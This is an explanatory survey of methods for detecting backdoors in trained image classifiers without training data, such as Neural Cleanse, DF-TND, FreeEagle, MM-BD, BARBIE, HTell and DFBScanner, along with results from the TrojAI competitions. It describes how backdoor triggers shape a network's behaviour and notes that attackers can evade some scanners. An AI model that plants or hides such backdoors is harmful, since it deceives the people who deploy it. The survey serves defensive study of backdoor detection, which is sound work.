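An inspector cannot search by name for a trigger made of faint noise, and such a trigger may not make any single unit look odd. Researchers who look for backdoors therefore usually test the whole classifier to find out whether it has a backdoor and, if so, which class is the target. Because the target must be one of the classifier's classes, the inspector can optimise an input or a set of features for each class in turn and check whether one class behaves differently from the rest.

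### Backdoors that work only on some classes

Fu and colleagues call a backdoor *class-agnostic* if it works on images of any class and *class-specific* if it works only on images from certain source classes. In their example of a face-recognition system, a class-agnostic backdoor lets in anyone who carries the trigger, while a class-specific one can be useless to everyone but the attacker.

Class-specific backdoors are harder to find because the trigger is more weakly associated with the target and because there are more possibilities to check. A classifier with 43 classes has 43 possible targets but 43 × 42 = 1,806 pairs of source and target classes.

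### Reconstructing a trigger from clean images

For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest patch that makes the network assign clean images to that class. If one class needs an unusually small patch, it is the suspected target. *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2020) searches every pair of classes for the smallest change that moves most images of one class into the other. Neither method needs the training set, but both need clean images of the classes, so they are not data-free.

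Both methods also depend on a guess about the trigger. *MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) compared them on CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs in ten classes. Neural Cleanse detected 93% to 97% of backdoors with a standard patch trigger, but only 33% to 37% when the patch was blended into the image. Xiang and colleagues' method detected 97% to 100% of backdoors with a faint chessboard pattern, but only 13% to 23% of those with the standard patch.

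### DF-TND: starting from noise

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks*, removed the need for clean images ("Trojan" is another word for a backdoor). Their data-free detector, DF-TND, starts from random images, which can be pure noise, and changes them to

*x̂* = (1 − *m*) · *x* + *m* · *δ*

where *x* is the random image, *m* marks which pixels to replace, and *δ* holds the new values. The optimiser chooses the changes that make units in the last layer before the head respond as strongly as possible.

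Activation maximisation can also be used to look for backdoors. Wang and colleagues reason that a backdoored network has a shortcut from the trigger to the target class that works whatever else is in the image. Optimising an image for a strong response should therefore recover the trigger, even when starting from noise. It did so in a ResNet-50 whose trigger was a small cross. If optimisation pushes different starting images towards the same class, that class is the suspected target.

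Wang and colleagues tested three architectures (VGG16, ResNet-50 and AlexNet) on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes. DF-TND separated backdoored from clean models with an average AUC of 0.99. However, an inspector with a single model needs a threshold to classify it, and an AUC doesn't specify one.

Fu and colleagues got much worse results when they ran DF-TND with its default settings and thresholds chosen to keep false alarms at about 5%. It detected 76% of class-agnostic patch backdoors in a ResNet-50 trained on 20 ImageNet classes, 23% in a GoogLeNet trained on traffic signs, and none in a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10. It never detected more than 38% of class-specific backdoors. They suggest that deeper networks produce better reconstructed images, which would explain why DF-TND worked best on ResNet-50. For class-specific backdoors, the shortcut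 that DF-TND tests for may not exist, because the trigger doesn't work on every image.

### FreeEagle: optimising features instead of images

Fu and colleagues base their own method, FreeEagle, on how a backdoor must work inside the network, rather than on reconstructing the trigger. The early layers detect the trigger along with ordinary features such as wheels or fur. For the trigger to determine the predicted class, the later layers must weaken the influence of the source classes' features and strengthen that of the trigger.

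The researchers expected this to leave a trace even when the trigger is absent. Given typical features of a source class, the later layers should still choose that class, but they should give the target class more probability than the other wrong classes. The probabilities are tiny, perhaps 0.01 for the target and 0.00001 for another class. Photographs don't show the difference reliably because some have clearer features than others, so FreeEagle makes its own features in five steps:

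1. Split the network in two. Fu and colleagues recommend the middle layer for networks of up to 30 layers and roughly the tenth layer for deeper ones. Everything from that layer on serves as the head, which is therefore much larger than the final layer alone.
2. For each class *c*, start with random features **h** and adjust them to minimise −log *p_c*(**h**) + *λ*|**h**|. Here *p_c* is the probability that the head gives to class *c*, and *λ* = 0.005 discourages extreme values. If the network replaces negative values with zero just before the split, FreeEagle does the same. It repeats the search once and averages the two results.
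3. Run each class's features through the head and record the probability of every other class.
4. For each class, average the probabilities that it receives from the other classes' features.
5. Measure how far the highest average lies above the rest, and compare this with what is normal for clean networks.

Optimising features is faster than optimising whole images because it skips the early layers. The form of the trigger also matters less, because the early layers turn both a sticker and a photographic filter into a list of numbers, even though the two look very different as pixels.

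### A worked example with four classes

Suppose that a network distinguishes birds, frogs, ships and trucks, and that a backdoor makes it classify anything with the trigger as a truck. These could be the probabilities, in parts per 10,000, with the diagonal set to zero:

| Features made for | Bird | Frog | Ship | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 0 | 5 | 3 | 90 |
| Frog | 2 | 0 | 2 | 100 |
| Ship | 1 | 1 | 0 | 110 |
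| Truck | 1 | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| **Column average** | **1** | **2** | **3** | **75** |

The head still classifies the bird features as a bird, since "truck" gets less than 1%. But "truck" is the favourite wrong answer for all three other classes, and its column stands out. The score is

*M* = (*v*ₘₐₓ − *Q*₃) / (*Q*₃ − *Q*₁)

where *v*ₘₐₓ is the highest column average, and *Q*₁ and *Q*₃ are the quartiles, the values that cut off the lowest and highest quarter of the averages. With the usual interpolation, *Q*₁ is 1.75 and *Q*₃ is 21, so *M* = 54 / 19.25 ≈ 2.8. If the average for "truck" were 4, as it might be in a clean network, *M* would be 0.5.

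A backdoor can also make the score unusually low. Suppose ships naturally resemble something else in the data, so their column averages 60. *Q*₃ rises to 63.75 and *M* falls to 0.18, although the backdoor is as strong as before. Fu and colleagues saw this with cats and dogs in CIFAR-10. FreeEagle therefore uses the distance from a typical clean score, |*M* − *M*₀|, with *M*₀ set to 1.0 for colour images and 1.5 for greyscale. The two backdoored networks in the example then score 1.8 and 0.82, and the clean one scores 0.5.

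The example also shows why FreeEagle works poorly on networks with few classes. With four classes, the highest average is used to calculate *Q*₃, so *M* can never exceed 3, however strong the backdoor is. Fu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and, for two-class networks, suggest using the difference between the highest and lowest averages.

A large number of classes causes a different problem when detecting class-specific backdoors. If the trigger worked only on ships, only the ship entry in the "truck" column would stay high. With four classes, that single entry of 110 would raise the column's average by 27.5. With 43 classes it would raise the average by about 2.6, and with 200 by only 0.55, which ordinary variation between classes could easily hide.

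### How well FreeEagle works

Fu and colleagues trained thousands of networks, including 200 clean ones for each of four main combinations of dataset and architecture. They used 30% of the models to choose a threshold with at most 5% false alarms and tested on the rest, repeating this ten times. The table gives the percentage of backdoored models detected for patch, blended and filter triggers, in that order:

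| Dataset and network | Classes | Class-agnostic | Class-specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, GoogLeNet | 43 | 99, 99, 100 | 89, 76, 84 |
| ImageNet subset, ResNet-50 | 20 | 99, 86, 99 | 74, 73, 78 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 10 | 98, 73, 85 | 71, 72, 74 |
| Handwritten digits, small network | 10 | 97, 81, 79 | 78, 70, 72 |

FreeEagle detected 62% of the models that label a sheep in a green meadow as a wolf, while DF-TND and Neural Cleanse detected none. The trigger is an ordinary scene, so a search for a small patch would not recover it.

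These figures apply only if the inspector has a threshold chosen for the same dataset, network and type of backdoor. When the researchers used one threshold for all their models, FreeEagle detected only 65%, with 4% false alarms. DF-TND detected 11% and Neural Cleanse 28%. The single-threshold figures are a better guide for someone who doesn't know what kind of backdoor to expect.

FreeEagle computes its score from the network alone, but the threshold came from models known to be clean or backdoored. Someone who has downloaded a single network can't tell how high a score is too high without training comparable models, which takes data, or borrowing a threshold from somebody else.

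Most of the class-specific results have held up in another laboratory. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) found in *BARBIE* that FreeEagle detected an average of 57% to 76% of class-specific backdoors on four datasets with 10 or 43 classes. It often failed on datasets with more classes. On CIFAR-100, it detected 99% of class-agnostic patch backdoors but only 5% of class-specific ones, as expected if averaging hides a single source class. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it detected neither kind, so averaging can't be the only problem.

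### MM-BD: the largest margin for each class

Wang and colleagues, a different group from the one behind DF-TND, designed MM-BD to work without any assumption about the trigger. Like DF-TND, it optimises whole images. For each class *c*, it looks for the image that maximises the *margin*, the gap between that class's score and the highest score of any other class:

*r_c* = max over *x* of [*g_c*(*x*) − max over *k* ≠ *c* of *g_k*(*x*)]

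Here *g_c* is the class score before the network converts it to a probability. The search starts from 30 random images and keeps the largest margin it finds.

Wang and colleagues expect the target class to have an unusually large margin. Images of an ordinary class, such as birds, vary in species and pose, but a trigger looks nearly the same in every image that contains it. The network therefore overfits to the trigger, which raises the target class's score and lowers all the others.

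They illustrate this with a simple network whose class scores are weighted sums of the pixels. Suppose it classifies every training image correctly with a margin of at least *τ*. For a clean image **x** from source class *s*, this means

**w***ₛ*·**x** − **w***ₜ*·**x** ≥ *τ*

where *t* is the target class. With the trigger **v** added, the same image has to go to the target:

**w***ₜ*·(**x** + **v**) − **w***ₛ*·(**x** + **v**) ≥ *τ*

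Adding the two lines cancels the image and leaves **w***ₜ*·**v** − **w***ₛ*·**v** ≥ 2*τ*. The trigger alone must therefore raise the target's score relative to the source's by at least twice the margin that training guarantees for an ordinary image. This explains the idea but doesn't prove that the method works, because deep networks aren't weighted sums and a natural class could also have a margin above 2*τ*.

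To decide whether the largest margin is suspicious, MM-BD fits a bell-like curve with a long right tail (a gamma distribution) to the margins of the other classes. It then calculates

*p* = 1 − *H*(*r*ₘₐₓ)^(*K* − 1)

where *K* is the number of classes and *H*(*r*ₘₐₓ) is the share of the fitted curve below the largest margin. The power allows for the fact that the largest of many ordinary margins is bound to be fairly large. With ten classes, a margin above 99% of the curve gives *p* = 0.09 and raises no alarm, while one above 99.5% gives *p* = 0.04. MM-BD reports a backdoor when *p* is below 0.05 and names the class with the largest margin as the target. An inspector can therefore use it on a single model, without any reference models.

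For most attacks, Wang and colleagues tested 30 backdoored models, and they counted a detection only if MM-BD also identified the right target class. On CIFAR-10, it detected an average of 98% of backdoors that worked on images from all other classes and 85% of those that worked on images from only one. The rule should flag 5% of clean models, but it flagged 13%, probably because nine other classes are too few to fit a curve reliably. A stricter threshold of 0.005 removed the false alarms but lowered overall detection from 91% to 82%. There were no false alarms on CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet, although the Tiny ImageNet test had only ten clean models.

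MM-BD compares one class with the others, so it fails when every class is the target of some backdoor and no ordinary class remains for comparison. Outlier detection among units has the same masking problem. MM-BD also finds weak backdoors less often. In one series of attacks, it detected one of ten models when the trigger worked 11% of the time, and all ten when the trigger worked 94% of the time. This is a minor fault, since a trigger that seldom works is less dangerous.

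False alarms from clean models are more worrying. A network trained on far more examples of one class than of the others can have a large margin for that class even without a backdoor. Some clean networks also have *intrinsic backdoors*, natural patterns that change the prediction when added to an input. Wang and colleagues think these may explain the weaker results on three-dimensional point clouds, where MM-BD detected seven of ten backdoored models and wrongly flagged two of ten clean ones. In a speech-command test, it classified all 20 models correctly.

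### BARBIE: letting classes compete

BARBIE also optimises features from the middle of the network, but it makes two sets for each class. Zhang and colleagues obtain the *ordinary* features **u***ₖ* much as FreeEagle does, by making the head as confident as possible in class *k*. For the *isolated* features **v***ₖ*, they also lower the other classes' probabilities. In a backdoored model, the target class's ordinary features may mix real features with those of the trigger, and its isolated features should contain more of the trigger.

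The method then measures how much of one class's features it takes to overrule another's. The *relative competition score* is the smallest *β* for which the head classifies

(1 − *β*) **v***_b* + *β* **u***ₖ*

as class *k*. A score of 0.2 means that class *k* takes over when it supplies a fifth of the mixture, so class *b* is easy to overrule. At 0.7, class *b* is hard to overrule.

Backdoored networks can have classes that are unusually hard or unusually easy to overrule. In a first experiment with real images, two classes in a clean CIFAR-10 network had average scores of 0.52 and 0.44. The target class of a class-agnostic backdoor averaged 0.65. The source class of a class-specific backdoor averaged 0.32, and the target class of a backdoor with a different trigger for every image averaged 0.17. BARBIE therefore treats both high and low scores as suspicious. It uses each score, the averages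 for each class, the differences between them, and the spread and shape of the whole set.

Zhang and colleagues calculate the range of each of these measures in known clean models and widen it somewhat. They classify a model that falls outside as backdoored. Without the widening, the false-alarm rate was 16% to 22%.

The tests covered more than 10,000 models and 14 types of attack. On the four main datasets, BARBIE detected 91% to 100% of class-agnostic backdoors and 84% to 100% of class-specific ones, with false-alarm rates between 0.3% and 3.7%. It also did well on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, where FreeEagle often failed. When BARBIE used only the ordinary features, without the isolated ones, its average detection rate on CIFAR-10 fell to 41%.

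BARBIE needs no images, but in these tests it used about 60 clean models for each dataset, all with the same architecture and training data as the suspect model. A platform might have such a collection for a popular task, but is unlikely to have one for a rare disease. When the researchers checked CIFAR-10 models against clean models trained on pictures of clothing, average detection was 79%, and 43% for class-specific filter triggers. They also chose different settings for each dataset, and an inspector with an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which to use.

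### Comparing the methods

A patch trigger on CIFAR-10 is the closest to a common test. The table combines results from the developers' own papers, except that Fu and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse and DF-TND:

| Method | Class-agnostic detected | One source class detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 90% | 7% | 0–5% |
| DF-TND | 0% | 0% | 2–4% |
| FreeEagle | 98% | 71% | 3–5% |
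| MM-BD | 100% | 90% | 13% |
| BARBIE | 100% | 93% | 4% |

The methods that look for one change that works on all images lose almost all of their ability to detect a backdoor when it has a single source class. FreeEagle, MM-BD and BARBIE lose much less. The comparison is rough, because MM-BD's figures are for ResNet-18 and the others are for VGG-16, and the attacks weren't identical.

Yu and colleagues obtained far worse results in 2026, when they tested all five methods on 1,350 backdoored and 232 clean models. They used the official code and chose new thresholds for each combination of dataset and architecture:

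| Method | Backdoored models detected | Clean models flagged | Average time per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 47% | 15% | More than 24 hours on Tiny ImageNet |
| DF-TND | 7% | 9% | 2.5 hours |
| FreeEagle | 35% | 13% | 9 minutes |
| MM-BD | 35% | 19% | 7 minutes |
| BARBIE | 88% | 59% | 1.7 hours |

DF-TND flagged clean models slightly more often than backdoored ones, so it was no use for telling them apart here. BARBIE still detected most backdoors but also flagged more than half of the clean models. Its detection rate was also scored more leniently, because BARBIE doesn't name a target class, while the other methods had to name the right one.

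Yu and colleagues were testing rivals to their own method, so their results aren't neutral either. But their models were more varied, with about a dozen architectures and many kinds of attack. They suggest that BARBIE raised false alarms because they had trained their clean models from scratch with different random starting points. If clean models differ this much, a range based on one group won't fit another. The attacks in their tests may also have left weaker traces, since Fu and colleagues usually put the trigger in 20% of the training images for class-agnostic backdoors, and Yu and colleagues in 10%.

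False alarms matter most to a platform, because most uploaded models are presumably clean. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 models have a backdoor. At Fu and colleagues' pooled rates, FreeEagle would flag 65 of them and 396 clean models, so about one in seven flagged models would have a backdoor. At the rates Yu and colleagues measured, BARBIE would flag 88 backdoored models and about 5,850 clean ones. FreeEagle could still help choose models for closer inspection, but a flag from either method would not justify removing a model automatically.

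A model that passes a scan may still have a backdoor. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient detector can catch every possible backdoor, even with full access to the weights. Passing is therefore evidence only against backdoors like those the scanner has detected before.

The running time depends mainly on how much of the network the optimiser has to go through and how many classes there are. Fu and colleagues measured 81 seconds for FreeEagle on a ten-class VGG-16 and 1,058 seconds on a 43-class GoogLeNet, where Neural Cleanse took ten hours. MM-BD goes through the whole network but is still fast on small networks, taking 27 seconds for CIFAR-10 in its developers' tests. On Tiny ImageNet, Yu and colleagues measured averages of about half an hour for both FreeEagle and MM-BD, and more than five hours for BARBIE. Half an hour per model is a lot for a platform with thousands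 of models, and nearly all of that time goes into repeating an optimisation for every class.

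## Testing a classifier for backdoors with random features or weights alone

FreeEagle, MM-BD and BARBIE run a separate optimisation for every class, which takes half an hour or more on a network with 200 classes. HTell, which Yu and colleagues compared with them in 2026, feeds random features to the network's head and checks whether one class gets too many of the responses. This requires no optimisation and takes about a hundredth of a second. Other detectors examine only the network's weights, without running it.

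### How HTell works

Yu and colleagues argue that a backdoor enlarges or distorts the region of feature space that the head assigns to the target class. A random point is then more likely to fall inside that region, so an inspector can detect the backdoor without knowing the trigger.

The scan takes five steps:

1. Feed noise images through the backbone and record the range of the features. Yu and colleagues used 32 images whose pixels were random numbers between 0 and 1.
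2. Choose how to draw random features. If the recorded features are never negative, HTell draws each one uniformly between 0 and 1. If they can have either sign, it draws from a bell curve (a Gaussian) centred on zero. The standard deviation *σ* is at least a third of the largest absolute value from step 1, so that the draws cover the observed range.
3. Feed *N* random feature vectors to the head and record *pₙᵢ*, the probability that the head gives to class *i* for vector *n*.
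4. Summarise the responses of each class, usually by their average, *rᵢ* = (1/*N*) Σₙ *pₙᵢ*.
5. Report a backdoor if the largest *rᵢ* exceeds a threshold *τ*, and name that class as the target.

The averages add up to 1, so an equal share is 0.1 in a network with ten classes and 0.023 in one with 43. Yu and colleagues set *τ* to 0.179 for one group of ten-class classifiers that read house numbers, and to 0.081 for a similar group with 43 traffic signs.

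For one architecture, PreactResNet18, the method replaces the average with *rᵢ* = √(Σₙ *pₙᵢ*²), which gives more weight to confident responses. Suppose two classes both average 0.2 over 100 vectors, but one gets 0.2 every time while the other gets 1 for 20 vectors and 0 for the rest. The first scores 2 on this measure and the second about 4.5. The measure also grows with the number of vectors, *N*, so a threshold is valid only for the *N* used to set it.

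Like FreeEagle, HTell uses reference models to set its threshold. Yu and colleagues trained 85 clean and 485 backdoored models, then chose the distribution, the measure and *τ* for each architecture to detect as many backdoors as possible while keeping false alarms below 5%. An inspector could reuse their settings only for those architectures.

### What random features measure in a linear head

If the head is a single layer, the score of class *i* is *zᵢ* = **w***ᵢ*·**h** + *bᵢ*, and we can calculate what the random features measure. A feature drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 averages ½, so the average score is

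E[*zᵢ*] = ½ Σⱼ *wᵢⱼ* + *bᵢ*

or half the sum of the class's weights plus its bias. A feature drawn from a Gaussian centred on zero averages 0, so the weights drop out of the average:

E[*zᵢ*] = *bᵢ*, with standard deviation *σ*|**w***ᵢ*|

Here |**w***ᵢ*| is the length of the weight vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Take two classes, two features and *σ* = 1:

| | Ordinary class | Target class |
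|---|---|---|
| Weights | (2, −1) | (3, 1) |
| Bias | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average score, uniform features | ½ × 1 + 0 = 0.5 | ½ × 4 + 0.5 = 2.5 |
| Average score, Gaussian features | 0 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation, Gaussian features | √5 ≈ 2.24 | √10 ≈ 3.16 |

The difference between the target's score and the other score is *h*₁ + 2*h*₂ + 0.5. With uniform features this is always positive, so the target always scores higher. With Gaussian features the target scores higher only about 59% of the time, and without the bias it would do so exactly half the time, even though its weight vector is longer.

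A longer weight vector makes a class come first more often only when there are more than two classes. Suppose that ten classes have no bias and their scores vary independently, but one class's scores are spread twice as widely as the others'. That class comes first for about 24% of the random feature vectors instead of 10%. It also comes last unusually often, but this doesn't offset the gain because coming last counts the same as coming second. So in a two-class network with signed features and a linear head, the average response can expose an unusual bias but not an unusually long weight vector.

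Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, explain how training on triggered images can change a class's weights and bias. For a triggered image with features **h** and predicted target-class probability *pₜ*, a training step adds (1 − *pₜ*)**h** to the target's weights and (1 − *pₜ*) to its bias, both scaled by the same factor. If the features are never negative, this step does not lower any of the weights. Clean images have the same effect on their own classes, but the triggered images all raise the weights and bias of the single target class.

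An inspector who can read the weights of a linear head can calculate ½ Σⱼ *wᵢⱼ* + *bᵢ* directly, without random features. Random features are more useful for heads with several layers, where this formula doesn't apply, or when she can run the head but not read its weights.

### How well HTell works

Yu and colleagues built a benchmark of more than 6,000 backdoored and 700 clean models, with 14 architectures and 21 kinds of attack. The main results come from 4,850 of the backdoored models and 426 of the clean ones, none of which they had used to choose the settings. HTell detected 99.03% of the backdoors and named the right target class. It flagged nine of the clean models (2.11%). A scan took 12.69 milliseconds on average with a graphics processor and 83 milliseconds on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer.

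On the smaller set of models used to compare detectors, HTell detected 99% of the backdoors and wrongly flagged 1.7% of the clean models. BARBIE detected 88% of the backdoors but wrongly flagged 59% of the clean models. FeatureRE, which reconstructs triggers in feature space and needs real images, detected 44% of the backdoors, wrongly flagged 12% of the clean models, and took more than three hours per model.

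This is a large advantage, but Yu and colleagues trained both the test models and the reference models, mostly with the default settings of the same software. HTell may well do worse on models uploaded to a platform, because many different developers train them in different ways.

The benchmark also includes several harder tests:

| Test | Backdoors detected | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
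| CIFAR-10, the hardest of the four main datasets | 682 of 700 | 4 of 147 |
| Trigger in only 1% of the training images | 43 of 48 | 1 of 60 |
| Backdoor in a reused backbone | 119 of 120 | 0 of 60 |
| A few stored bits changed after training | 39 of 40 | 0 of 20 |
| Triggered training images keep their true labels | 86 of 88 | 3 of 30 |
| A different target for each source class | 693 of 700 | 8 of 210 |

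The 1% test matters because part of HTell's signal could come from class imbalance. The attacks in the main benchmark usually alter 10% of the training images. If all of these get the target's label, the target class roughly doubles in size in a ten-class dataset and becomes about 20 times as large in a 200-class one. A class that has grown this much might have larger weights and a larger bias even without a trigger. At 1%, the target class in CIFAR-10 grows by only about a tenth, yet HTell still detected 90% of the backdoors, so imbalance can't explain the whole signal. Imbalance could still cause false alarms for clean models trained on very uneven data.

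The result for reused backbones is harder to explain because the attacker controls only the backbone, while the user trains the head on images for a new task. Yu and colleagues attribute the result to an abnormal region around the target class, but their linear-head argument assumes the head learned from triggered images.

The attacks in the last two rows of the table required a variant of the method, because there may be no single class that stands out. If the trigger makes the network classify birds as cats, cats as deer, and so on through all the classes, every class gains about equally. The variant, HTell-SIM, compares the whole list of class responses with the average list for clean models and flags the network if the two differ too much. It can't name a target class, and it flagged a tenth of the clean models in the test with unchanged labels.

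Drawing the features from the wrong distribution does much more damage than most of these attacks. For each architecture, the table names the distribution that suits it and compares the results with those from the other one:

| Architecture | Suitable distribution | Backdoors detected with it | Detected with the other | Clean models flagged with it | Flagged with the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
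| PreactResNet18 | Gaussian | 98.1% | 57.1% | 1.1% | 9.1% |
| EfficientNet | Gaussian | 96.8% | 62.5% | 0% | 10% |
| VGG16 | Uniform | 98.7% | 75% | 0% | 12.5% |
| ResNet18 | Uniform | 99.1% | 81.3% | 1.1% | 8.2% |

Step 1 usually leads to the right choice, but SqueezeNet is an exception. Its features are never negative, yet HTell works better on it with Gaussian features because the network's head uses convolutions and averages the responses over the image. An inspector checking an unusual architecture might not know that it was an exception too. An attacker who knows how HTell works can also evade it in many cases.

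### Outlying weights in the last layer

The simplest weight test is older than HTell and doesn't need reference models. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021) averages the last-layer weights of each class, sorts the averages and calculates

*Q* = (largest − second largest) / (largest − smallest)

If four classes average 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.09, *Q* is 0.06 / 0.08 = 0.75. If the largest average were 0.04, *Q* would be 0.33. Published tables for Dixon's Q test, a standard test for a single outlier in a small sample, give the threshold for *Q*. If *Q* exceeds it, the inspector reports a backdoor and names the class with the largest average as the target.

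The linear-head formulas imply that the *Q* test should work when features are between 0 and 1, because a large average weight then raises a class's score for almost any input. A large average weight doesn't have this effect when features are signed. In a test by Yu and colleagues with eight different patch triggers, the *Q* test detected every backdoor in GoogLeNet and none in PreactResNet18, whose features are signed. The *Q* test also doesn't use the bias. Yu, Fang and colleagues found a ResNet18 in which the backdoor had hardly raised the target class's average weight but had given that class the largest bias. In the comparison of detectors, the *Q* test found 58% of the backdoors, with 16% false alarms.

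Yu, Fang and colleagues' method, DFBScanner, combines up to 62 measures of the last layer. They include each class's average weight, the length of its weight vector, its bias, the sum of its weights and bias, and how far its direction differs from those of the other classes. DFBScanner averages the chosen measures into one score per class and compares the list of scores with the average list for clean models. If the lists differ too much, it reports a backdoor and names the class with the highest score.

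A scan takes about a millisecond on an ordinary processor, excluding the time to load the model. The best-known result is from a test with 210 clean models, in which DFBScanner detected 97.17% of backdoored models with 0.95% false alarms. In the larger test, with 382 clean models, detection stayed at 97.22% but false alarms rose to 4.19%. CIFAR-10 was again the hardest dataset, with 90% detected and 7% false alarms. Choosing the measures separately for each architecture helped only a little, since using all 62 for every architecture still detected 96% in the smaller test. Like HTell, DFBScanner needs reference models, and its developers trained 160 clean and 864 backdoored models.

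A backdoor may also leave traces much earlier in the network. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) measures how closely each class's direction aligns with the weights of the first few layers, adds up the values above a cutoff, and looks for a class whose total is an outlier, meaning a standard score above 3. If the mean and standard deviation are calculated over all the classes, no class in a ten-class network can score above 3, so the rule would work only with more classes.

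### Learning from many known models

Researchers can train a second classifier on networks known to be clean or backdoored, so they don't have to decide in advance which weights should look odd. *Backdoor Attack Detection in Computer Vision by Applying Matrix Factorization* (Hossain and Oates, 2022) does this with features extracted from the weights of image classifiers and object detectors. *An anomaly detection approach for backdoored neural networks* (2022) needs only clean networks. It fits a statistical model to the weights of clean face-recognition networks and flags a network whose weights are unlikely under that model.

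Much of the evidence comes from TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. It began in 2020 and ran a series of competitions in which teams received labelled models and submitted detectors. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) then tested the detectors on models that the teams hadn't seen. This is a fairer test than one where a detector's developers also train the test models.

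Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, entered a very simple detector. They write all of a network's weights as one long list and proceed in four steps:

1. Divide the weights in each block by their standard deviation. If all the networks started from the same pretrained model, subtract that model's weights.
2. Keep the 25 blocks that best separate clean from backdoored networks.
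3. From these blocks, keep the 1,000 individual weights that best separate them.
4. Fit a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the 1,000 values into a probability that the network has a backdoor.

The final report of the programme, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), gives results for another approach, which computes summaries such as the mean, the extremes and various norms of the weights and trains a classifier on those. These are the AUC values for both:

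| Round and task | Weight summaries | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 10, object detection | – | 0.96 |
| 11, image classification | – | 0.99 |
| 12, malware detection | 0.99 | – |
| 13, object detection | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| 14, reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 15, question answering | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 16, reinforcement learning | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| 17, malware detection | 0.99 | – |
| 18, malware detection | 0.72 | – |

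Most of these results are excellent, and the same method works on images, text and game-playing agents. But the linear classifier did no better than guessing in round 13, where the test models and their triggers differed from those used in training. The best detector in that round reconstructed triggers and scored 0.93. Reese and colleagues call trigger reconstruction arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as the models grew, while weight analysis was faster but got worse on large models.

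Nobody fully understands what the linear classifier detects. Huster and colleagues expected backdoored networks to have larger weights, because they must react strongly to a small trigger. But in round 11, the average size of the weights predicted which networks had a backdoor no better than chance. A classifier given the size of the weights in each block separately was right 64% of the time. Huster and colleagues also suspect that a network with spare capacity can store a backdoor without obvious changes to the rest of its weights. If so, a large network trained on an easy task would be the hardest to inspect.

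### Why trained detectors fail on unfamiliar networks

The list of weights has a different length in every architecture, so Huster and colleagues train a separate classifier for each one. They generally need about 50 models per architecture that are already known to be clean or backdoored. With far fewer models than weights, some weights will separate the clean models from the backdoored ones by chance. In round 9, they had only about 23 models for each classifier, and many classifiers did poorly.

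Two networks with the same architecture may not be comparable weight by weight. Swapping two hidden units together with their connections reorders the weights without changing the function the network computes, so networks trained from different random starting points can use the same position for different things. Huster and colleagues address this by sorting the values within each block. For traffic-sign classifiers trained from scratch, sorting raised the AUC from 0.44 to 0.90. For networks fine-tuned from a shared pretrained model, whose units already line up, sorting destroyed useful information and lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80 in one case. The inspector therefore needs to know whether the suspect network was trained from scratch or fine-tuned from a shared model.

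Summaries of the weights avoid the problems of length and order, but they still differ between architectures. Suppose some summary is 0.3 for clean ResNets and 0.4 for backdoored ones, but 0.6 and 0.7 for VGG networks. A detector trained on ResNets would learn a cutoff of about 0.35 and flag every VGG network, clean or not. *ArcGen* (2025) tries to remove this kind of difference during training. A second network is trained to predict the architecture from the detector's features, while the detector is trained to produce features that make this impossible. The detector is also trained to produce similar features for models with the same backdoor but different architectures. In tests on 16,896 models, ArcGen generalised better than existing methods.

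Ignoring a network's architecture may make a detector less accurate. One TrojAI team designed a detector that treats a network's layers as an unordered collection, partly so that it would work on unfamiliar architectures. Reese and colleagues report an AUC of 0.68 for it in round 11, where the linear classifier, trained separately for each architecture, reached 0.99.

Differences in architecture may not have been the main obstacle for TrojAI's detectors. Reese and colleagues conclude that many of them worked well despite differences in architecture and source data but were extremely sensitive to learning rates, training length, model accuracy and the kind of trigger. This doesn't necessarily contradict *ArcGen*, because the TrojAI teams usually had training examples of each architecture. When NIST ran detectors from each of three early image-classification rounds on models from the other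 two, several did well only on their own round, though one team's detectors generalised better.

One of TrojAI's more successful methods for inspecting a network without reference models was to train several "student" networks to imitate the suspect and look for discrepancies between their weights and the original's. The students replace the reference models, but training them requires inputs.

### How many alarms are right

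As with FreeEagle and BARBIE, the share of HTell's alarms that are right depends on how common backdoors are. If a share *π* of the models has one, the chance that an alarm is right is

0.9903*π* / [0.9903*π* + 0.0211(1 − *π*)]

For a platform with 10,000 models, this gives:

| Share with a backdoor | Backdoors detected | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 990 | 190 | 84% |
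| 1 in 100 | 99 | 209 | 32% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 211 | 4.5% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes, because nearly all the models are clean in each case. If 1 in 1,000 models has a backdoor, about 21 of every 22 alarms are false.

The false-alarm rate is uncertain, because nine false alarms among 426 clean models are compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 4%. If 1 model in 100 has a backdoor, the share of alarms that are correct could therefore be anywhere from 20% to 50%. DFBScanner's two published results give almost the same range, with 51% correct using the false-alarm rate from the smaller test and 19% using the rate from the larger one.

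If 1 in 1,000 models has a backdoor, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.1% for half the alarms to be right. The inspector could lower her false-alarm rate by raising the threshold, but she would then miss some backdoors. The published tests are too small to show whether she had reached 0.1%. To be reasonably sure, she would need to test about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm.

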